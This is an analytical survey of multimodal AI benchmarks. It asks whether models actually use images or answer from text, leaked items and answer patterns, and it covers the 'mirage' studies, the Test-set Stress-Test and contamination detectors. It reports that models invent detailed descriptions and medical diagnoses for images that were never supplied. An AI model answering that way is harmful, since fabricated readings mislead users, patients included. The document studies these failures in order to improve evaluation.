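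Scores without images have since risen. Brown and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o scored 52.3% on MMMU's multiple-choice validation items without the images, close to what GPT-4V scored with them. Yuan and colleagues gave the text of each item eight times to five smaller models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, the set of school science diagrams, so they evidently need the diagram for only a minority of AI2D questions. GLM-5.2 with its added encoder scores 63.6% on MMMU without images and 7.8 points more with them.

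The text-only score on MMMU has risen from about 35% to over 60%, though the questions have not changed. Better language models and leaked answers could both have contributed. Either way, a text-only score from 2023 doesn't show how well a 2026 model would do without the images, so a developer who publishes a new MMMU score needs to rerun the text-only test on the new model.

### Descriptions of images that were never there

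The most discussed study of no-image performance is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Stanford University. *Mirage* uses its title word for a reply that treats an absent image as if it were present, and distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details when describing an input it did receive.

They first wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and floor plans. They sent these to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any image and without mentioning that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

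On average, the models gave such replies more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro reported the number on a Texas number plate and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail.

The rate depends on what the prompt implies. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Falsely stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The companies' consumer apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through the programming interfaces that researchers use, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get a made-up description.

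In a further experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent image, 200 times each: a skin photograph, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered both, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers told the model that an image was attached, so the experiment is more like a failed upload in an automated system than a user forgetting to attach a file.

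Ahmed and colleagues suggest that models behave this way because their training data pair each question with its proper image, so they never learn what to do when the image is missing. A model may then answer as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to photograph and ask about noteworthy things, which would explain the excess of disease. The team's training results fit the first part of this explanation, since models trained to decline blank images stopped answering from them.

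### Does the text contribute more than the image?

Asadi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams). The others are MMMU-Pro and two video benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The prompts were identical in both conditions, and the multiple-choice prompts required the model to select an answer. The only difference in settings was that GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort without images, because high effort sometimes led to endless loops. Spot checks found no significant difference in accuracy between the two levels.

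The study's main measure is the "mirage score", the share of its accuracy that a model keeps without the images:

mirage score = no-image score ÷ accuracy with the image

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the formula ignores chance. A model that guesses at random with and without the images has a mirage score of 100%, although it has learned nothing from the text. The VQA-RAD questions in this study all have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

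Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark they tested, the no-image score was larger than the image gain. Their own counts allow a check for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options, so chance is about 20%. For MMMU-Pro, the paper gives four options, or 25%, but the benchmark's standard form has up to ten, and random choice then scores about 12.8%. The last column shows both possibilities:

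| Benchmark | Model | With images | No images | Image gain (points) | No-image score minus chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 | 23.8 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 | 12.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 39.9 | 17.9 |
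| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 22.9 or 35.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 24.6 or 36.8 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 19.6 or 31.8 |

Even before any correction, the claim is false for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA, where 36.7 is more than 32.1, and on MedXpertQA-MM, where 39.9 is more than 37.9. The counts may come from different runs than the study's main comparison, but they are the only exact no-image results in its text.

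The comparison also understates the images' contribution, because the no-image score includes whatever random guessing would earn. After subtracting chance, the image contributes more than the text for Gemini-3-Pro on all three benchmarks, however many options MMMU-Pro had. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro with four options, the text contributes 22.9 points and the image 28.1, which reverses the claim. With ten options, the text contributes 35.1 points and the claim stands. Gemini-2.5-Pro's results support the claim throughout. Chance-corrected scores would lead to the same conclusions, since the correction divides both sides of the comparison by the same number.

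So the universal claim is wrong, but the study's broader finding holds. All nine no-image scores are at least 12 points above chance, and most are more than 20 points above. The MMMU-Pro results are the most striking, because the benchmark's designers had removed the questions that text-only models from 2024 could often answer. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, so a newer model does not necessarily depend more on the text.

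In the same study, a small text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions beat radiologists on similar ones. The study also describes B-Clean, a method for removing questions that models can answer without images.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

In the tests above, nobody told the models that the images were missing. Researchers who screen questions for a new benchmark often do tell the model, and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested both approaches with GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. In the second run, they told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess with reasons.

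Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored higher without the announcement in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, higher with it in five, and the same in two. If the announcement made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

One would expect the reverse, since permission to guess should reduce refusals. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two different ways: it reasons cautiously from the question alone when it detects that the image is missing, but also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes an image is present. The result is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because the longer instruction may have changed how much the model reasoned or how it weighed the options. The experiment also covers only one model.

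Whatever the explanation, a benchmark designer who screens questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some that the model can answer without the image in an ordinary run. The unannounced version is the better test for interpreting a published score, because it differs from the original run only in the missing image. The announced version is still worth running as a second measurement, since it shows how well the model does when asked to guess.

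With the images removed, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset than when it didn't. The main experiment's prompts named the dataset both with and without images, so a laboratory that leaves the name out may get lower no-image scores from the same model.

### What a no-image score cannot settle

Suppose a photograph shows the state capitol in Lincoln and the question is "What is the capital of Nebraska?" A model that knows the answer will get it right without the photograph. Given the photograph, it might ignore it, use it to confirm the answer, or identify the building, and it would reply "Lincoln" in each case. The no-image score shows that the model could have answered from the text, but not whether it did so when the image was present.

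The image gain has a similar limitation, because it is a net figure. Images can turn right answers into wrong ones as well as the other way round:

image gain = share right only with the image − share right only without it

GPT-5.1's gain of 28.1 points on MMMU-Pro could mean that adding the images corrected its answers to 28.1% of the items and made none wrong, or that it corrected 40% and made 11.9% wrong. Publishing both shares would distinguish these cases, although some answers will change by chance if the model's answers vary from run to run. A model could also use the images without any net gain, or gain a lot without using the right part of them.

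An average can also hide large differences between kinds of question. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten fields, including pathology, scanned documents and video frames, and found image gains ranging from 1.2 to 77.3 points.

There is a theoretical reason to suspect that models sometimes do ignore images. Ahmed and colleagues show that, under the standard training objective, the best possible model that ignores images does worse than the best possible model that uses them by exactly

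H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the question nearly gives the answer away, both terms are small, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. This shows that such a model could come out of ordinary training. It does not show that any particular model is one.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activations of two open models. They labelled a model's reply to a question with its image as mirage-like if the model had given the same answer, in similar words, without the image. They then trained a simple classifier to predict this label from the model's activations while it had the image. On radiology questions, the classifier was right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, where guessing would be right half the time.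 A classifier given only the text of the replies was right about 60% of the time.

So the activations contain some information about whether a reply will match the one the model gives without the image. But a model that uses an X-ray to correctly report no pneumonia will also match its blind guess of "no pneumonia", and will get the same label. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that a mirage cannot be recognised from the reply alone when the image is present, and that their evidence is correlational. They also question whether mirages are a single phenomenon, and hypothesise that a model sometimes forms a false internal picture and sometimes answers from the text without forming any picture.

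Asadi and colleagues argue that accuracy and a plausible explanation are not enough to tell visual understanding from a good answer based on text. They recommend that evaluations routinely report the difference between scores with and without images. They do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid, and they did not identify the internal mechanism behind mirages.

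## Finding out why a question can be answered without its image

A model may score 50% without the images because it knows the facts that the questions ask about, because the answers follow a pattern it has learned, or because the questions were in its training data. Each cause needs a different fix, so the benchmark's designers cannot tell from the score alone what to change.

### Knowledge, patterns and leaked questions

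"What is the capital of Nebraska?" allows a knowledge shortcut, because a model can answer it without looking at the map. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* suggests asking instead for the capital of the area highlighted in the image, so that the model has to read the map before it can use its knowledge. Other questions don't require outside facts because their wording gives the answer, such as one about the shape of "the round dirt circle".

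Pattern shortcuts are harder to spot because each question, read by itself, seems to need its image. CV-Bench, a benchmark of counting and spatial questions about photographs, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues counted the answers and found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and that a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that mentioned one. A model that has learned these patterns can answer nearly all of those questions correctly from the text alone.

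The third cause is contamination. RealWorldQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, has an item that asks for the speed limit on a road and offers 25, 35 and 45. The right answer is 35, and only the sign in the photograph shows it. A model that met this item in training may simply remember that 35 goes with it. (One right answer proves nothing, of course, since a guess succeeds one time in three.)

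Replacing all of CV-Bench's questions with new ones from the same template would remove any leaked items, but books would probably still be the closer object most of the time. Balancing the answers would remove that pattern, and keeping the questions secret would prevent leaks, but neither would stop a model from answering a question about Nebraska's capital from what it already knows.

Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, draw a related distinction between semantic shortcuts, which a careful reader can find in a single item, and statistical ones, which may show up only across many items. They note that the two overlap, since a semantic shortcut also produces a statistical regularity. Questions about the sizes of household objects can contain both. In VSI-Bench, the test based on videos of rooms, dishwashers average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation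 of only 3.4 cm. A model could estimate a dishwasher's size without the video because it knows how big dishwashers are or because it has seen the answers to similar questions. Ceiling lights are much harder to guess, because they average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

### How models come to learn a benchmark's patterns

Skewed answers are common in VSI-Bench. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2", and certain objects tend to come first or last in questions about the order in which things appear in the video. Brown and colleagues built a simple program that answered the object-size questions mostly from the average size of each kind of object in the other questions. It scored 61.4% under the benchmark's graded marking, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that relies on the most frequent answers.

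Patterns in the test questions may matter even for ordinary models, which aren't trained on those questions, because developers often train on data that resembles a benchmark and can carry the same patterns. Zhou and colleagues argue instead that benchmarks for multimodal models are mainly exposed to semantic shortcuts, since the models aren't trained on the test questions.

Brown and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using rooms that are not in the test, and trained an open video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them:

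| | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the video | 36.7% | 57.1% | 20.4 |
| Without the video | 25.9% | 44.7% | 18.8 |

A developer could announce the 20-point improvement in good faith, since the model never saw a test question. But the score rises almost as much when the model gets no video, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model became better at understanding rooms. The trained model may still have used the video when it had one.

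*TopoPerception* avoids the problem by using the same question and the same five options for every image, so the text carries no information about which answer is right. The images are abstract line patterns in three classes of equal size, so a model that ignores the images can't expect to score more than 33.3%. Few benchmarks could adopt this design, because it limits the test to a single question.

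### The Test-set Stress-Test

A no-image run shows what a model can already answer from the text. It does not show what a model could learn to answer if it picked up the benchmark's patterns. Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure this, and recommend that designers run it before they release a benchmark. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
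2. Train a text-only language model on four of the parts, giving it the questions, options and right answers but no images.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Start again from the original model and hold out a different part, until each part has been the held-out one once.
5. Average the scores over all the questions, and subtract the score that the same model got before this training.

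The subtraction in the last step is what isolates the patterns:

gain = score on held-out questions after training − score before training

If the model already knew that Lincoln is the capital of Nebraska, that answer counts in both scores and doesn't affect the difference between them. The difference mostly reflects what the model learned from the other questions in the benchmark.

The language model in these experiments was Qwen2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, its score is the average probability that it gives to the right option, so a model that is 60% sure of the right answer earns 0.6. Numeric questions get graded credit for closeness. The results vary widely between benchmarks:

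| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMMU (validation, multiple-choice) | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which have the largest gains, both use questions generated from templates. MMStar's designers, by contrast, chose its questions to require the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to chance on both MMStar (24.2%) and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%), so a designer who ran only the no-image test would have considered the two equally sound. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

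VSI-Bench often has several questions about one room, so the model might have learned about particular rooms rather than general patterns. To check, Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in the same part. The gain fell only slightly, to 17.0 points. The CV-Bench figure is less certain. It ranged from about 13 to 18 points when they repeated the procedure. It would be 18.4 if the model's answers before training that gave no valid option were counted as wrong instead of being given the credit for a random guess.

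#### What the result for MMMU means

Training on MMMU's own questions raised the model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not raise the average probability it gave the right option. The two measures can disagree because accuracy counts only the model's top choice. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on one four-option question and 0.2 on another, where it prefers a wrong option. After training, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the right option is the top choice on both. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 100%, while the average probability has fallen from 0.55 to 0.50.

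Either way, the gain is small compared with GPT-4o's no-image score of 52.3% on the same kind of question. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without the image mostly because of what they learned in pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), and much less because of patterns in the benchmark. Larger language models do better on MMMU without images but no better on VSI-Bench, which fits this conclusion.

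MMMU may still have patterns that the model did not learn. Brown and colleagues call the gain a lower bound, since a stronger model might learn more. The training set was also small. MMMU has 847 multiple-choice validation questions, so the model trained on fewer than 700 at a time, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench.

The result also doesn't hold for MMMU-Pro, where the small language model trained by Chandak and colleagues chose the right answer about half the time from the options alone. The extra options, written by experts and GPT-4o, probably introduced patterns that the original lists did not have.

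A more basic limitation is that the subtraction in the Test-set Stress-Test cannot separate knowledge from contamination. If Qwen2-7B or GPT-4o had memorised some MMMU items in pretraining, those answers would raise the score before training, just as general knowledge does. The test still helps to rule out patterns as the main cause.

### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues used a similar idea to show how well a text-only model can do on a medical benchmark. ReXVQA has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies, covering matters such as whether a finding is present, where it is, or which diagnosis fits. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed.

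On a held-out test set, this model beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays it had never received, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Contamination of the original model is unlikely to explain these results, because that model came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

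The experiment is strong evidence about the test, because if a model can beat radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray, beating them does not show that a model can read X-rays.

The result is much weaker evidence about the other models in the comparison. They scored lower than the text-only model, so they evidently did not exploit the patterns as fully, and some of their right answers may well have come from the images. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the text-only model had learned how questions and answers go together by practising on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the radiologists presumably had not. The result also does not show that every benchmark is equally easy to exploit. MMMU, for instance, has no comparable training set.

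### Looking for contamination

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, distinguish two ways a benchmark can leak. The text of an item may appear in the data used to train the language model, or the image and text may appear together in the later multimodal training data. Text can leak before the benchmark exists, since a language model may have been trained on textbooks or websites containing questions later collected in MMMU. Deleting every copy of MMMU from the training data would not remove those original pages.

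Contamination is hard to separate from knowledge because a model that has read a textbook may have learned the subject, the wording of the exercises, or both. Learning the subject is legitimate and would help with a new question on the same topic, whereas remembering an exercise helps only with that exercise or a close copy.

Developers can search their own training data for copies of benchmark questions. The report on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, found contamination in over 16% of the items in MMLU, a text-only exam benchmark, according to *MMBench-Live* (2026). Many developers don't publish such a search, and outsiders rarely have access to the data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

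#### Comparing a model with its own language model

The MMStar paper proposes a measure of leakage during multimodal training. It compares the multimodal model's no-image score with the score of the language model inside it, as that model was before it learned to process images:

leakage = max(0, no-image score − score of the original language model)

If multimodal training has improved a model's answers to questions shown without their images, the reasoning goes, some of those questions may have been in the training data. This improvement, called leakage, averaged 4.9 points on MMMU, 8.9 on MMBench and 3.0 on MathVista across 16 models. Sphinx-X-MoE had the highest leakage on MMMU, at 17.9 points.

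But the measure depends heavily on how well the original language model follows the answer format. The figures above use plain questions. Using the language models' scores with two worked examples in the prompt instead changes the estimates for MMMU considerably:

| Multimodal model | No-image score | Leakage, plain questions | Leakage, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 43.6% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |
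| Monkey-Chat | 32.4% | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 32.2% | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| TinyLLaVA | 30.0% | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 33.1% | 7.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the apparent leakage disappears for three of the five models, and about half of it disappears for Sphinx-X-MoE. Multimodal training had probably taught these four models to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected form. TinyLLaVA's estimate doesn't change, but its language model scored below random choice both times, so it may have failed to give usable answers even with the examples.

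The measure can also miss contamination if the original language model had already memorised an item, because the subtraction removes that item from the result. A positive figure may instead reflect facts or patterns the model learned legitimately in multimodal training. The averages for MMMU and MathVista are a reason to look further, but they don't show that either benchmark leaked.

#### Contaminating models on purpose

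The best way to check a contamination detector is to try it on models known to be contaminated. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B directly on the test items of MMStar and RealWorldQA, then tried several detection methods on them.

The leakage measure worked in most cases but failed in one. After three training passes through the MMStar items, LLaVA's score with images rose from 37.8% to 50.7%, but its score without images fell from 19.4% to 8.7%, so the measure would have shown no leakage. The measure also requires an uncontaminated version of the model for comparison, which outsiders seldom have.

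Park and colleagues propose changing the image instead. For the speed-limit item, an image generator produced a similar road with a sign that reads 45, so that the right answer moved to a different option. A model that reads the sign should get both versions right, while one that remembers the item may still answer 35. On MMStar, the difference was large:

| Model | Original images | Altered images |
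|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, contaminated | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The clean models did better on the altered images, apparently because the generator often made the important detail larger and clearer. The method also detected models that had trained on reworded versions of the questions, which a search for exact copies would miss.

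These models had seen the test items up to three times in concentrated training, but real contamination may be much more dilute. In a more realistic trial, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture once. Its score on the original items did not rise (51.8%, compared with 52.1% for the clean model). It scored 1.8 points lower on the altered images than on the originals, a difference of eight answers out of 440, which could easily be chance. A little contamination may therefore be hard to detect and fairly harmless, at least for a small model. *MMBench-Live* cites experiments in which larger models gained more from contamination.

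The method also works only if the answer depends on the image, a limitation that matters for MMMU. Changing the picture beside "What is the capital of Nebraska?" would not change the answer, so the test can't distinguish a model that knew the fact from one that remembered the item. Park and colleagues included MMMU and MathVista in one of their training mixtures, but they tested for contamination with RealWorldQA and MMStar. Their results do not establish whether any released model was trained on MMMU or MathVista.

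#### Shuffling the options

Song and colleagues test for memorization differently, by moving the right answer to another position in the list and checking whether accuracy falls. Their theory is that a model trained on the test questions remembers the original order. When they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, shuffling the answers lowered its accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points. Shuffling hardly changed the accuracy of a version that had not been trained on those questions.

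Among released models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 2.4 points on the ScienceQA test questions and 5.3 on the training questions. The drop on the training questions is not evidence of anything improper, because those questions are meant for training. The drop on the test questions is weak evidence of contamination, since models can be sensitive to option order for other reasons. In Park and colleagues' comparison, this kind of test did not detect contamination reliably.

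### Memory or ordinary exam technique?

Without images, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset, which may be another sign of contamination. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the structure of these datasets from public training questions and leaked test questions.

If a model does better when the prompt names the benchmark, it may have memorized some of the dataset, but the name can also help in other ways. "MicroVQA" suggests that the missing picture is from a microscope, and the added sentence may also make the model more likely to answer. Testing an invented name that gives the same hint about the subject would help to separate these explanations. If the real name still worked better, memory of the dataset would be a more convincing explanation.

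The most detailed attempt to separate memory from exam technique comes from *VMMU*, the benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions. Five closed models averaged 51.5% without the pictures, about twice the chance level of 25.9%. To find out why, the researchers sorted the replies of two of the models by how each had reached its answer, with a language model helping and people checking the results:

| How the model reached its answer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini-3-Pro |
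|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge or ruling out options | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| Guessing | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Claimed to remember the question | 0% | 9.9% |
| Question did not need the picture | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Gemini's claims to remember a question were not very reliable. It was right on 54% of the questions it claimed to remember, compared with 68% of those it answered by knowledge or elimination. The researchers checked all 253 claims against the original exams and confirmed only 56. Removing these 56 questions changed the five models' average score with pictures by just 0.06 points. The researchers conclude that the models used what they knew and crossed out unlikely options, as students do, and that contamination did not cause the high no-image score.

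The small change is less reassuring than it seems, because the 56 questions are only about 2% of the benchmark. Even if all five models had answered all of them correctly, removing them would have lowered the average by less than a point. The models' scores on the 56 questions, which can be worked out from the published averages, are more informative. On average, the models got about 64% of these questions right, compared with 67% on the whole benchmark, and Gemini got about 82% right, compared with 86%. If Gemini had seen these questions before, that did not noticeably help it.

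The sorting has a weakness because it relies on what the models wrote. A model can output a memorized answer with no sign that it was memorized, or with a plausible reason attached. The study makes ordinary exam technique the more likely explanation for most of the no-image score, but it can't rule out that some of the score comes from undetected memorization.

Questions written after a model's training ended offer a cleaner test of whether it memorized the answers. If the model does much worse on them than on older questions of the same kind and difficulty, memory is a likely reason. If its no-image score stays as high, knowledge or patterns are more likely. *MMBench-Live* extends this approach by continually renewing its questions. However, it is difficult to make old and new questions comparable, and a drop in the score may only mean that the new ones are harder.

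## Testing whether a right answer depends on what the image shows

A run without images shows what a model could answer from the text, but not whether it uses the image when it has one. To find out, a tester can change the image so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. The tester can also keep the original image and ask about a detail the model should have needed to answer the original question.

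### One question, two pictures

Suppose a tester takes two photographs of the same table, one with a cup to the left of a plate and one with the cup to the right. For each photograph, the tester asks, "Is the cup to the left of the plate?"

| Model | First photograph (right answer: yes) | Second photograph (right answer: no) | Accuracy | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the photographs | Yes | Yes | 50% | No |
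| Reads them correctly | Yes | No | 100% | Yes |
| Confuses left and right | No | Yes | 0% | No |

A model that ignores the photographs can use only the question, which is the same for both. It never gets both right if it always gives the same answer, and gets both right on a quarter of such pairs if it guesses separately each time. MME's accuracy+ also uses pairs, but changes the question instead of the image.

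The last row shows why the tester should look at the answers as well as the marks. A model that confuses left and right fails every pair, but its answer changes whenever the photograph does, so it must be using the photograph.

Ordinary accuracy only partly determines the pair score. If a model's accuracy is a, and a is at least 50%, the share of pairs it gets entirely right lies between

2a − 1 and a

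A model with 80% accuracy might get both answers right on 60% of the pairs and one right on the other 40%, or it might get both right on 80% of the pairs and both wrong on the rest. In the first case, it may have ignored the pictures in as many as 40% of the pairs, and readers could not tell this from the published accuracy alone.

The benchmarks NaturalBench and MMVP (2024) use paired images to test whether a right answer depends on what the image shows, as the VQA v2 dataset did in 2016. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites MMVP as evidence that models failed to distinguish images with clear visual differences.

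The two pictures in a pair should differ only in the detail the question asks about. If every photograph with the cup on the left also has a window in the background, a model can pass by checking for the window. Closely matched pictures prevent this, but they also make the test harder, because the model has to detect the one difference. A failure on a very similar pair may therefore mean that the model used the images but missed a small detail.

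### One mathematics problem, several versions

MathVerse and DynaMath apply the same principle to mathematics. MathVerse moves information between the text and the diagram of a problem, and DynaMath changes the numbers or the figure. A simple problem about the longest side of a right-angled triangle shows what each change can reveal:

| Version | Text | Labels in the diagram | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
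| Lengths in the text | "The short sides are 3 and 4. Find the longest side." | 3 and 4 | 5 |
| Lengths only in the diagram | "Find the longest side." | 3 and 4 | 5 |
| New lengths in the diagram | "Find the longest side." | 5 and 12 | 13 |

A model can solve the first version without looking at the diagram. If it solves that version but fails the second, it can do the calculation but probably can't read the labels. A model could also pass the second version by guessing "5", because the triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 is so common in textbooks, so the third version tests for that guess.

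A wrong answer to the third version can help explain why the model failed. A model that answers "5" again has probably relied on memory or habit, while one that answers "12.8" has more likely read the labels and made a mistake. The altered speed-limit sign that Park and colleagues used to detect contamination works the same way.

Like CircularEval, a rule that gives credit only for solving every version of a problem heavily penalises occasional mistakes. A model that solves each version 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all ten versions of only 35% of the problems, even if it used the diagram every time.

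### MMEvalPro's linked questions

Adding linked questions to existing test items requires no new images. In *MMEVALPRO*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) took multiple-choice items from MMMU, MathVista and ScienceQA and had graduate students write two more questions for each. The perception question asks what the image shows, and the knowledge question asks for a fact or rule that the solution uses. Two people who had not written the questions then checked each set of three. The benchmark has 2,138 sets, or 6,414 questions, although the paper's counts for the three sources add up to only 2,068 sets. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers all three questions correctly.

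Part of the motivation was that discarding items that don't need their images would not have solved the problem. Huang and colleagues judged that 43% of ScienceQA items but only 3% of MMMU items don't need their images. Yet GPT-4o answered 46% of the MMMU items correctly from the text alone, compared with 26% for random choice.

Joint credit makes guessing much less effective. Random choice scores 29.0% on the individual questions, so it should get all three right about 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 = 2.4% of the time, and the published figure is 2.5%. Every score therefore falls when the rule changes, including that of a person who knows some answers and guesses the rest. Chance-corrected scores remove this effect. The results below are for models from 2024, and give the three sources equal weight:

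| | Original items | All three right | Original items, corrected | All three right, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.3% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 53.0% | 8.1% | 32% | 6% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 67.6% | 28.5% | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 30.1% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 61.4% | 31.2% | 44% | 29% |
| Graduate students | 72.7% | 62.9% | 60% | 62% |

The students lost about ten points under joint credit, but their score corrected for guessing hardly changed, so losing credit for lucky guesses can explain all of their drop. It explains much less of the models' drop, since GPT-4o's corrected score fell from 49% to 28%.

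Joint credit also widens the gap between models that have the images and models that don't. GPT-4o scored 11.7 points higher with the images than without them on the original questions, and 22.0 points higher on the triples. On the items from MMMU, GPT-4o beat the students on the original questions, 54.9% to 49.2%, but lost to them on the triples, 25.1% to 38.1%.

The joint score alone does not show whether the model's right answers depended on reading the image. A more direct check is whether a model that gets the original item right is also more likely to get its perception question right. For the MMMU items, Huang and colleagues' figures are:

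| | Perception questions answered correctly, all items | Perception questions answered correctly, where the original answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| Graduate students | 80.7% | 93.6% |

Students who solved the original item had usually read the image correctly. For the two models, solving the item made no difference to whether they had read the image correctly, so a right answer to an MMMU item was no evidence that GPT-4o had read the part of the image the perception question asked about. GPT-4o's two figures are also almost equal on the ScienceQA items (77.5% and 77.2%), and the second is slightly lower on the MathVista items (57.3% and 53.6%).

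This result is uncertain partly because GPT-4o's published averages aren't fully consistent. They imply a score on the original MMMU questions nearly eight points higher than the one in the main results, perhaps because the figures come from different runs. The students' advantage was also much smaller on the other two sources, where they answered most perception questions correctly. But neither model showed any link on any of the three sources, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

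### High scores on MMMU and low scores on puzzles for children

Models that can solve exam questions without reading the image carefully may do badly on questions that test little besides careful looking. *BabyVision* contains 388 such questions of 22 types, which Chen and colleagues based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. A model must, for example, follow a line through a tangle, find two identical patterns, or count stacked blocks. About two thirds of the questions require a written answer instead of a choice, so guessing helps little. Two experts had to agree on each answer, and 16 adults with university degrees took the whole test.

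Chen and colleagues tested models available in January 2026, at the highest reasoning effort and with three runs each:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |
| Following lines across intersections | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Completing logical patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
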